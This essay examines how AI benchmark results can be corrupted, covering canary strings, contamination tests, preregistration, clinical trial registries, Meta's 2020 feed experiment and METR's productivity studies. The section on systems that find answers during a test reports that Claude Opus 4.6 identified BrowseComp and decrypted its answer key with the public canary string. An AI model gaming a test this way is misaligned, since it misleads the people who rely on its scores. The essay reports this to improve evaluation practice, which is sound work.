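According to jmason.ie, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes it an assistant, reproduce the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports the same for Claude 3 Opus and two models from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also gave the correct string in an informal trial in 2024. Most of these reports come from individuals who tried a few prompts, but the method is simple enough to repeat.

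*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* takes the string as evidence that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. jmason.ie suggests that language models do well on benchmarks because they were trained on the test data.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 states that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, so OpenAI left the benchmark out of its published results. In a test quoted on jmason.ie, GPT-4-base recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks. This is much better evidence about those four tasks than the string is, because the model reproduced the test material itself.

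According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that Google chooses not to filter for canary strings. It searches for the text of benchmark questions instead. Google's method is hard for outsiders to assess because his confirmation came in a forum discussion.

The post argues that this approach leaves three kinds of material in the training data: benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude, published transcripts of models working through test problems, and specialists' discussions of a particular question. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filter should catch the transcripts and discussions, with or without a canary, because it looks for the questions themselves. The commenter considered filtering for questions stronger than filtering for canaries but would have preferred to do both.

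The reply does not address benchmarks that Google never thought of. A developer must already have a question to search for its text, but one search for the canary string finds every file marked with it. A text search can find copies that have lost the string, so a developer who wants clean data has little reason to use only one method.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's tests, Anthropic says it drops documents from its training data if they contain the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. It sometimes drops whole collections of associated documents. Claude Opus 4.5 nevertheless reproduces the BIG-bench string, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* finds that Anthropic's public statements are not detailed enough to explain how. One possibility, which nobody outside Anthropic can check, is that a page broke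 the string across two lines or formatted it oddly, so that an exact search missed it but the model could still learn the digits.

### From the string to the test cases

A model can learn the string without being trained on any test cases, because people quote it in blog posts, forum discussions and papers about contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a source of false positives.

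How strongly a model's ability to reproduce the string suggests that test cases got into its training data also depends on how the developer filters that data. Google doesn't filter out pages that quote the string, so Gemini would probably learn it whether or not the search for benchmark questions worked. Suppose Gemini would reproduce the string with probability 90% if no test cases got through and 95% if some did. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that cases got through should raise that estimate to only about 51% after seeing Gemini reproduce the string.

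The string is more informative for Claude Opus 4.5, because it shows that at least one page got past a filter that should have removed it. That page may still have been a blog post with no test cases. A developer could settle this by searching the training data for the string and publishing what kinds of documents contain it.

The opposite inference, that a model didn't train on the cases because it can't reproduce the string, is at least as weak. The string may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it, or the developer may have trained the model not to output it. Copies of the cases may also lack the string. As Zhang and colleagues note, anyone can easily remove it, and many test sets draw on older public material that never had it. If a benchmark's questions come from a published exam, for example, the exam stays on the web without the string.

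Anthropic found such copies in its own data. Besides canaries, it used two filters based on the text of the cases. One removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, so a page quoting four pairs would pass. The other compared runs of 20 consecutive tokens and removed documents in which more than 40% of these runs matched a test. A writer can defeat this comparison by changing every twentieth token, because every run of 20 then contains a change and none match.

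After this filtering, Anthropic still found reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models. It had searched for them because a model gave an answer that didn't follow from its working. The model had to find a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator to the denominator. It made a small mistake, arrived at 27,903/32,768 and wrote out the sum of those two numbers. The sum is 60,671, but the model gave 237, the correct answer to the question. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation.

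The model's competition score can't reveal this problem, because a memorised answer counts the same as a calculated one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports 99.79% on AIME 2025 and warns that contamination may have inflated the figure. Anthropic recommends attaching canary strings to published model answers as well as to the tests. This would help with future copies if the people posting them comply.

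Chen and colleagues distinguish exact contamination, where a test case itself appears in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where a reworded or reformatted version appears. They count both as contamination but acknowledge a debate about the second, because it is hard to tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out. A canary doesn't help resolve that debate, because a reworded copy usually doesn't include one.

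### Tests with a known error rate

Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly by searching the training data. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found that only nine came with enough information about how far the training data overlapped with the tests. For four of the nine, the developers had released the training data, and for the other five they had published their own analysis of the overlap. With most models, outsiders have to look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour, and they need to know how often a model not trained on the test would show the same traces by chance.

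Asking for the BIG-bench string gives a yes or a no. Exposure, a measure that Nicholas Carlini and co-authors introduced in 2019, can also detect a string that a model has partly learned but cannot recite. The evaluator draws the canary at random from a set R of possible strings before placing it in the files. After training, the tester ranks all the strings in R by the probability that the model assigns to them. If the canary comes in at rank r, then

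exposure = log₂|R| − log₂ r,

where |R| is the number of strings in the set.

Suppose the evaluator drew the canary at random from 1,024 strings. If the model assigns it the highest probability, its rank is 1 and its exposure is 10. At rank 32 the exposure is 5, and at rank 512 it is 1. If the model was never trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely. The probability of an exposure of x or more by chance is then at most 2^(−x), which is about 3% for an exposure of 5 and 0.1% for an exposure of 10.

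There are too many possible identifiers (3 × 10^38) to rank them all, but a tester can compare the real one with a random sample. If the model assigns it a higher probability than 999 others, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. That error rate is exact only because the canary was chosen at random. It would not hold for a memorable phrase, because a model might assign it a high probability without having seen it in the test files.

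Exposure still measures only whether the model was trained on the string, not whether it was trained on the cases. Yonatan Oren and co-authors developed a test that uses the cases themselves. In many benchmark files, the order of the questions is arbitrary. A model trained on the file may have learned that order along with the questions, whereas a model that never saw the file should not favor that order over any other.

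The tester first computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order. They then shuffle the questions m times and compute the probability of each shuffled version. If b of these versions are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The p-value is the chance that a clean model would favour the published order at least this strongly. If the published order beats all 999 shuffled versions, the p-value is 0.001. If 49 of them do as well or better, it is 0.05. If about half do, it is about 0.5, which is no evidence of contamination.

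This calculation is valid only if the published order was random. If the creators sorted the questions from easy to hard or grouped them by subject, a clean model might assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, and the test would wrongly flag the model as contaminated. Creators can prevent this by shuffling the questions with a seed from a randomness beacon before they publish the file.

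The permutation test also misses many cases. It relies on the original order of the questions, which is lost when a developer shuffles them before training or when people post single questions on a forum. According to Zhang and colleagues, tests that work without access to the training data may need the material to appear there a certain number of times. Such tests also fail when developers train their models to hide what was in the training data. The tester also needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services don't provide.

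| Test | What a positive result shows | Chance of a false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the string | The model met the string | Almost none for the string, unknown for the cases | Unmarked copies, strings seen too rarely |
| Exposure | The model met the string, even if it can't recite it | At most 2^(−exposure) | Unmarked copies |
| Permutation test | The model met the cases in their published order | The p-value | Shuffled, reworded or scattered copies |

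Knowing a test's error rate is of little use if the tester hides how many tests they ran. Someone who tests 30 clean models and accuses any with a p-value below 0.05 has about a 79% chance of accusing at least one, if the results are independent. A tester who reports only that accusation has chosen the case after seeing the outputs. Testers should publish the list of models and benchmarks beforehand and report every result.

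Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions is a rougher test for contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that OpenAI claimed a high score for GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces and reported no contamination. Others later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. A gap that large is hard to explain without memorisation. Smaller gaps are ambiguous because newer problems may be harder, and there is no formula for the chance of a false alarm.

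### How much contamination changes a score

A p-value of 0.001 is strong evidence that a model was trained on the test, but it doesn't measure how much this helped. The effect may be tiny if each case appeared only once among trillions of words. To measure it, a researcher needs versions of the same model trained with and without the test material, which outsiders don't have for commercial models.

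*LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) creates this comparison artificially, using 2,048 new tasks, half database queries and half short Python programs. In each task, the model has to complete the code by choosing one of four values. A made-up registry determines the right value, and the task contains no clues to it. A model that hasn't seen the registry can only guess, so it should score about 25%.

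For each model and type of task, Singh trained two versions of the model. One learned the registry entries for half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, with every record repeated 32 times. He then gave all the tasks to both. Each task was therefore familiar to exactly one version, so the difference between the two scores can't come from some tasks being easier than others. The two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, produced 589,824 answers in total.

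| Model and tasks | Score without the answers in training | Score with them | Gain in points | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain on tasks with renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

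All the gains are too large to be chance. On a test of 1,000 cases, luck typically moves a score of 50% by about 1.6 points. The gains range from 3 to 11 points, which could easily change a ranking. Yet if a model either knows an answer or guesses, a gain of 10.66 points means that it learned only about 14% of the answers from training, and a gain of 3.22 points means about 4%.

The gains on reworded tasks matter most for canary strings. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the benefit, which suggests that an evaluator can't repair a leaked test simply by rephrasing its questions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each task kept the same unique registry code in every version. A model could have recognised that code, whereas a reworded exam question usually has no such label.

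The experiment doesn't show how large the gains would be in commercial models. Singh notes that he gave finished models a short extra round of training, which differs from encountering test questions scattered across the web. He also trained only one version on each half of the tasks, so the margins of error don't include differences between training runs. The setting that controls how strongly the extra training acts on the model ranged from about 0.28 to 0.44, and other values might well have given different gains. The main result is that prior exposure to a test can raise scores under controlled conditions. The size of the increase varies by model and test, so no single correction would fit every contaminated score.

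### Systems that find the answers during a test

Filtering and detection both deal with what a model learned before the test, but a system that can search the web may also find the test material while answering. The string can't protect against this, even if the developer removed every marked file from the training data.

BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, tests how well systems find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI published the answers only in encrypted form, but the key is the canary string, which is also public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers in 2 of 1,266 problems. It tried the same approach in 16 others and failed.

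Developers can filter for a canary string only if it is public, so the same string can't also serve as a secret key against a system that can look it up. A key has to stay secret, as the salt of a hash commitment does until the owner opens the commitment. Using the canary as a key was still useful for stopping people and crawlers from reading the answers by accident.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. But an answer taken from the key gives the benchmark no information about how well the model searches, whether or not it broke a rule.

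In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the published scores after improving its method for detecting such cases. When one copy of the model worked alone, the new check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic counted these as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several copies worked together, the check found 11. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those problems. The model got eight of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

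Both corrections lowered scores by 0.24 points, but they follow different rules. If Anthropic had counted all 11 team answers as wrong, the team's score would have fallen by 0.87 points to about 85.9%. A second attempt is a reasonable way to see what the model can do without the leak, but it also gives the model another chance at problems it might have failed the first time. An evaluator who chooses the rule before the run can't be suspected of picking the one that gives a higher score.

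The corrections are small, and they depend on someone noticing the problem. Anthropic's earlier check had missed all 14 answers, and its recheck covered only its best single-agent setting. Anthropic also had the complete records of the model's work, which readers of a benchmark score normally don't see.

Evaluators can make such leaks less likely by cutting off access to the web or blocking known copies of the test, as Anthropic did. But blocking misses copies the evaluator doesn't know about, and a test of web search can't cut off the web. The enclave in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot hid the prompts from the developer, which is a different problem from hiding the answers from a system with tools.

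### A mark that fixes no selection

Even if every developer excluded files containing the canary string from training, that would only keep the models from training on the cases. The string doesn't depend on the rest of the file, so an evaluator could add it to every file, wait for the outputs, and then reword a question or publish only the cases that suit them.

An evaluator who wants a fixed list of unseen cases therefore needs both a commitment and a canary. The canary protects the cases only while developers and everyone who copies the files cooperate.

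## Preregistered plans and the 2020 Facebook feed experiment

An evaluator with a fixed list of unseen cases still has to choose how to word the prompts, how many answers to collect and how to treat refusals. Each choice can change the score. A preregistered plan can fix these choices too.

Michelle Vaccaro of MIT measured how much such choices matter in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. She tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She combined nine models, three kinds of standing instructions, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of one experiment.

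On the index Vaccaro used, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below 0, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have picked defensible versions to report that models share the human bias, lack it or have the opposite one. She presents this as an illustration, not a finding about anchoring, and the spread includes real differences between models as well as noise.

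### What a plan has to fix

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a six-phase protocol for a whole evaluation. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods, and write and register a project plan. They then collect the data, analyse it and draw conclusions. Finally, they file a report alongside the plan and explain every departure from it. Vaccaro's template covers less of the process but covers the model and prompts in more detail.

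The table sketches such a plan. A shop claims that its customer-service assistant gives wrong refund information in fewer than 5% of its answers, and an outside evaluator tests this claim on a file of 4,000 questions that customers asked last month.

| Item | Sample entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full dated version name, all settings and the dates of the test | Switching versions after a bad result |
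| Prompts | The complete standing instructions, and each customer's question word for word | Rewording until the answers improve |
| Cases | The hash of the file, and a rule that draws 400 questions using a beacon value due one hour after registration | Picking easy questions |
| Number of runs | One answer per question | Rerunning and keeping the best score |
| Scoring | Two graders compare each answer with the refund policy, and a third settles disagreements. The assistant passes with at most 12 wrong answers | Relaxing the standard or the pass mark |
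| Exclusions | None. Refusals count as wrong, and so do answers still missing after three attempts to connect | Dropping awkward answers |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 400 questions, with no scoring before then | Stopping while the score looks good |
| Deviations | Log each one with its date and reason, and report the result with and without it | Hiding changes |

The pass mark of at most 12 errors in 400 answers follows from the shop's claim. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time makes about 20 errors in 400 answers and has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 94% chance.

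The rule for excluding answers can matter as much as the pass mark. If a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 75% when refusals count as errors and 83% when the evaluator drops them. Either rule is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it beforehand.

Stopping rules matter because each time an evaluator checks the results, they have another chance to find a difference by luck. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good systems in five equal batches. After each batch they test all the results so far for a difference at the 5% level, and they stop as soon as they find one. Their chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist is about 14%, compared with 5% if they tested only once, at the end.

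Vaccaro asks researchers to record the model's exact version and the date they accessed it, because companies can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a model that anyone can download, researchers can register a hash of the file instead. If an AI model grades the answers, its version and prompt also belong in the plan.

A plan can allow for surprises. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit beforehand to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and to switching to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. Researchers can also register a range of models and prompt wordings, provided they report the results for all of them.

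Carro and colleagues allow more changes. In their protocol, evaluators run pilots after registering and may adjust the analysis after a first look at the data, as long as they document this. Real projects need some of this freedom, but even a documented change may have been influenced by the outputs the evaluator saw, so readers should treat the new analysis as exploratory. Reporting the original analysis as well, as in the sample plan, lets readers see how much the change mattered.

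Nobody has yet shown how well PREP-Eval works in practice. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with one hypothetical example and five that apply the protocol to studies others had already published. They don't recommend it for evaluations on very short timelines, for purely exploratory work or for routine tests with settled methods.

Even a complete plan doesn't establish that the test measures the right thing. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should also publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests. One such assumption is that a model couldn't carry out a dangerous task if it fails the practice task used as a stand-in. An evaluator can put these assumptions in the plan, where outside experts can challenge them before anyone knows the result.

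### Registering a result that is already known

The date on a registered plan proves that the plan existed by then, but not that nobody had already run the experiment. This matters less in a drug trial, because researchers need months or years to recruit patients and can't easily do it in secret. Researchers can run an AI experiment in minutes without anyone else knowing.

Horton and co-authors wrote in 2023 that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because nothing else limits how many versions a researcher tries.

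Suppose a researcher looks for an effect that doesn't exist, and each prompt wording has a 5% chance of showing it by luck. If the results are independent, trying 60 wordings gives a 95% chance of at least one false success. At Horton's prices, that costs $60 and takes half an hour. The researcher then registers the successful wording and repeats the experiment as if for the first time. The lucky result will probably recur, because the questions are the same and the model answers them much the same way each time.

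Horton and co-authors' argument is stronger when the model and the questions are public, because a doubtful reader can try other wordings for a few dollars. Readers can't do this when the test set is secret, the model is unreleased, or people have to grade thousands of answers. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either because, as Vaccaro points out, it lets others repeat the reported version but doesn't show the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

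Besides the history of pilot runs, her template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. She accepts that researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Several other measures rely less on the researcher's word.

If researchers register a plan for models that don't exist yet, no outsider can try it on those models first. Developers can still test their own models privately before release, so such a plan does little to make their reports about those models more trustworthy. It also doesn't help a shop that needs to evaluate the assistant it uses today.

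With evaluator-only access, someone other than the plan's author holds the model or the cases and runs the plan once, after registration. The author can't test the plan beforehand, but readers have to trust the holder not to do so for the author. A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot could enforce the single run after registration if it accepted only prompts and settings matching a registered hash and published a count of all runs.

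The researcher can experiment freely on old questions, register one wording, and then test it on fresh questions that a beacon draws or that someone else writes afterwards. If none of the 60 wordings had a real effect, the chosen one has only a 5% chance of succeeding again. If the chosen wording really does change the model's behaviour, the result will hold on fresh questions but may not hold for other wordings, so a claim about the model in general requires a registered set of wordings.

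A company's servers can record when each prompt arrives, and these records could show that the registered prompts first arrived after registration. Vaccaro encourages researchers to keep complete logs themselves, because models change over time, but a researcher can leave trial runs out of their own log. A server log doesn't include prompts the researcher sends from other accounts or tries on a model at home. It also lets the company see the prompts, unless the company stores only salted hashes. When a developer evaluates its own model, it also controls the log.

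Carro and colleagues also suggest outside feedback on the plan as a remedy. If reviewers require even a small change, results the evaluator already has will no longer match the plan. This works well when repeating a study takes months, but an AI researcher can run the amended plan the same evening and withdraw it if the result is disappointing. Reviewers would do better to require new cases that the researcher doesn't have, and the registry should keep withdrawn plans visible.

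Fresh cases are probably the best choice for most evaluations. They let evaluators do honest pilot work and test a model already in service. They don't stop an evaluator from registering twenty plans and reporting one, so readers also need a public list of all the plans.

### What happened when clinical trials had to register

Medicine has much more experience with registration. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials published before and after 2000. All were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and tested drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease.

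| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop (p = 0.0005). In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Losing that freedom may therefore explain the drop.

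Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Every registered trial in their sample is recent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. A shift away from placebo comparisons is an unlikely explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

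The registered trials also weren't all preregistered in the strict sense. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 as first funded before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist, so some had probably enrolled patients before registering. Registering late may do little harm in a blinded trial, because the researchers usually don't learn which group is doing better until the end, but an AI evaluator who has already run the model knows the result.

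Registration also requires someone to compare the report with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, listed the outcomes it specified and searched the published paper for them. This took one to seven hours per trial.

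The papers correctly reported 76% of the promised main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, about five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that a paper disclosed, so only undisclosed changes counted as errors.

They found problems in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, and both said they lacked the space to report every promised outcome. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the new outcomes added in their papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also said that interested readers could compare the documents.

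An undisclosed change doesn't prove that a paper is misleading. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* reviewed the trials in their journal and found nothing that would alter the conclusions. But Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier research that included eight studies on the effect of switching outcomes. In half the trials, the switch favoured statistically significant results.

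AI evaluators could make the comparison much less work by writing plans that software can read. A program could check within seconds whether the report covers all 400 cases and uses the registered pass mark. It would be less able to tell whether the graders had changed what they counted as a wrong answer without reporting it.

### The Facebook experiment

All these remedies deal with changes the evaluator makes. A dispute over Facebook shows what can happen when evaluators preregister their experiment but the developer can still change the system.

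Before the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics agreed to study how Facebook and Instagram affected their users. Under the terms described in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. It couldn't censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers.

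*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the experiments, which studied the algorithm that decides which posts appear first. The researchers randomly assigned consenting users either to the usual feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. They had preregistered the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

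Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over the three months.

In AI evaluation terms, Meta was the developer, the academics were the evaluators, and the usual algorithm was the system under test. Nobody had committed to keeping the algorithm unchanged, even though the evaluators had preregistered their plan.

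### Sixty-three changes during the test

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, which it called "break-glass" measures. Many of them aimed to make false claims about election fraud less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, even though the changes altered the feed used as the control condition.

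Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate Meta dataset that records how often users viewed links to news sites. They sorted more than a thousand sources by a media-rating organisation's scores for factual reporting. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Scores from a second rating organisation gave similar results.

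Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the usual feed than on the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of this gap.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. For every 100 untrustworthy posts on the chronological feed, the usual feed showed about 59 in the same total number of posts. If the emergency changes cut the usual feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the usual feed would have shown about 78 without them. If the changes began on election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the figure without them would have been about 68. The usual feed would still have shown fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been 22% to 32% instead of 41%.

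These figures are approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted every post by users with two or more reports against them, not just links to poorly rated news sites. Bagchi and colleagues also say that a surge of misinformation around the election might have inflated their estimated drop.

Timing is another difficulty. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) uses a leaked congressional memo that he helped write to describe 12 of the 63 changes. One measure reduced the reach of posts with keywords about election fraud. Meta ended it on 30 November 2020, restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and ended it again later that month. In December 2020, Meta also suspended measures against likely hate speech and repeat sharers of false stories.

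Participants therefore used an algorithm that changed more than once during the experiment. The known dates also don't match the four-month drop very well, since several measures were off for part of that time. The other 51 changes might explain the mismatch, but the public doesn't know what most of them did or when they applied.

The changes are less likely to explain the finding on attitudes. If they reduced untrustworthy content on the usual feed, they increased the difference between what the two groups saw, yet the groups' attitudes still didn't measurably diverge. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that other results linked to how much untrustworthy content people saw may not replicate.

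### The reply and the observer's verdict

According to Jackson, the original researchers stand by their methods and results and say they had cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. In their paper, they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The experiment was a fair comparison because users were randomly assigned to a feed and both groups used Facebook over the same weeks. The difference between the groups is therefore a valid estimate of the effect of the algorithm Meta ran that autumn. Readers go wrong when they apply the result to the algorithm Facebook uses in ordinary times.

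The general caution didn't give readers enough information to avoid that mistake, because it covered the possibility that another algorithm might behave differently, but not the fact that the tested one had changed midway. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on the emergency measures in October 2020. Several Meta employees were co-authors of the project's papers, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

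Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was an independent observer of the partnership. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he calls the studies rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy. But he doesn't consider the project a model for future work, because the researchers had only "independence by permission" from Meta.

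Wagner's examples concern Meta's influence over the agenda, not interference with results. In one, reported in UW–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he said Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner saw that this could be read as an attempt to weaken the case for regulation.

Accounts of the researchers' access to data differ in emphasis. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wagner and several researchers said Meta had provided virtually everything they asked for. In UW–Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs*, Wagner objects that Meta held all the data and gave the researchers only certain kinds. Both accounts can be true, because researchers can't ask for records they don't know about.

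In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the study's co-authors, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), reject the stronger accusation that recent research of this kind let companies control how variables were coded. They agree that companies have too much power over access to data.

### A fixed plan for a changing system

The five guarantees show where the experiment was strong and where it depended on Meta.

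| Guarantee | Did it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged list | Only for the researchers' plan | They preregistered the experiment, but Meta changed the algorithm during it |
| Fair draw | Yes, between the two feeds | Chance assigned the feeds, though only among users who had agreed to take part |
| Unseen cases | No | Meta knew about the experiment and ran both feeds |
| Full reporting | In part | Meta couldn't censor findings, but the paper left out the 63 changes |
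| Right population | Not for ordinary times | The results describe the feed around a contested election |

There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study. The changes had another obvious purpose, and Bagchi and colleagues say only that a company could conceivably adjust its algorithm to look better while researchers are watching. But the published record would look much the same if a company had done that. Although the researchers had registered their plan, Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm.

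One solution would have been to keep a third group of users on the September version of the algorithm throughout, so that the researchers could measure the effect of the emergency changes directly. But Meta would have had to withhold protections against hate speech and false election claims from those users during a tense election, which would be hard to justify.

A dated log of changes would have avoided that problem. Meta could have recorded each change as it happened, published a salted hash of the log every day and released the log after the experiment. The researchers could have planned from the start to report results separately for the periods before and after major changes. The hashes wouldn't have revealed a change that Meta never logged, so an outside auditor would also have needed access to the system's records.

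Evaluators of commercial language models face the same difficulty, because a company can change a model, its filters or its standing instructions during a test. Evaluators can check for this by asking the same 100 questions at the start and end. That would usually reveal a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30%, but not one from 10% to 12%. A company that recognised the repeated questions could also keep its answers to them the same while changing its other answers.

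## An experiment in which AI changed which tasks were submitted

Meta changed the algorithm during the Facebook experiment. METR didn't control the AI tools in its experiments on programmers' productivity either, but the bigger problem was that the tools changed which tasks programmers submitted. METR asked programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. By the second experiment, many programmers were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

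### Tasks listed before a coin flip

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The tasks were typically bug fixes or new features and took two hours on average. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

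Each programmer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

METR had a good reason to fix the tasks before the coin flip. Some earlier experiments had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both without adding useful work. It may write longer code for the same purpose, or a programmer may split one change into three. If the task is already on the list, researchers can measure how long it takes instead. The programmer still has some freedom, because a short description doesn't determine exactly what to build.

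To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining error. The change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. The forecast adjusts for difficulty, and the coin flip can't have influenced it because the programmer made it beforehand. By chance, the tasks with AI had somewhat longer forecasts. A simple comparison of average times shows 34% more time with AI, and the adjusted figure is 19%.

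The programmers therefore took longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues caution that the result applies to experts working on large projects they know well, and that later models might speed up the same people.

Programmers could also bias the result by abandoning tasks after the coin flip. Three programmers left seven tasks unfinished without AI, and four left six unfinished with it. Those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI, so unfinished tasks don't explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out that heavy users of AI had declined to join because they would lose their tools on half of their tasks. One participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for this reason.

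### The second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Pay fell to $50 an hour. In February 2026, METR announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that the results were an unreliable measure of AI's effect on productivity and that it would redesign the study.

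| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

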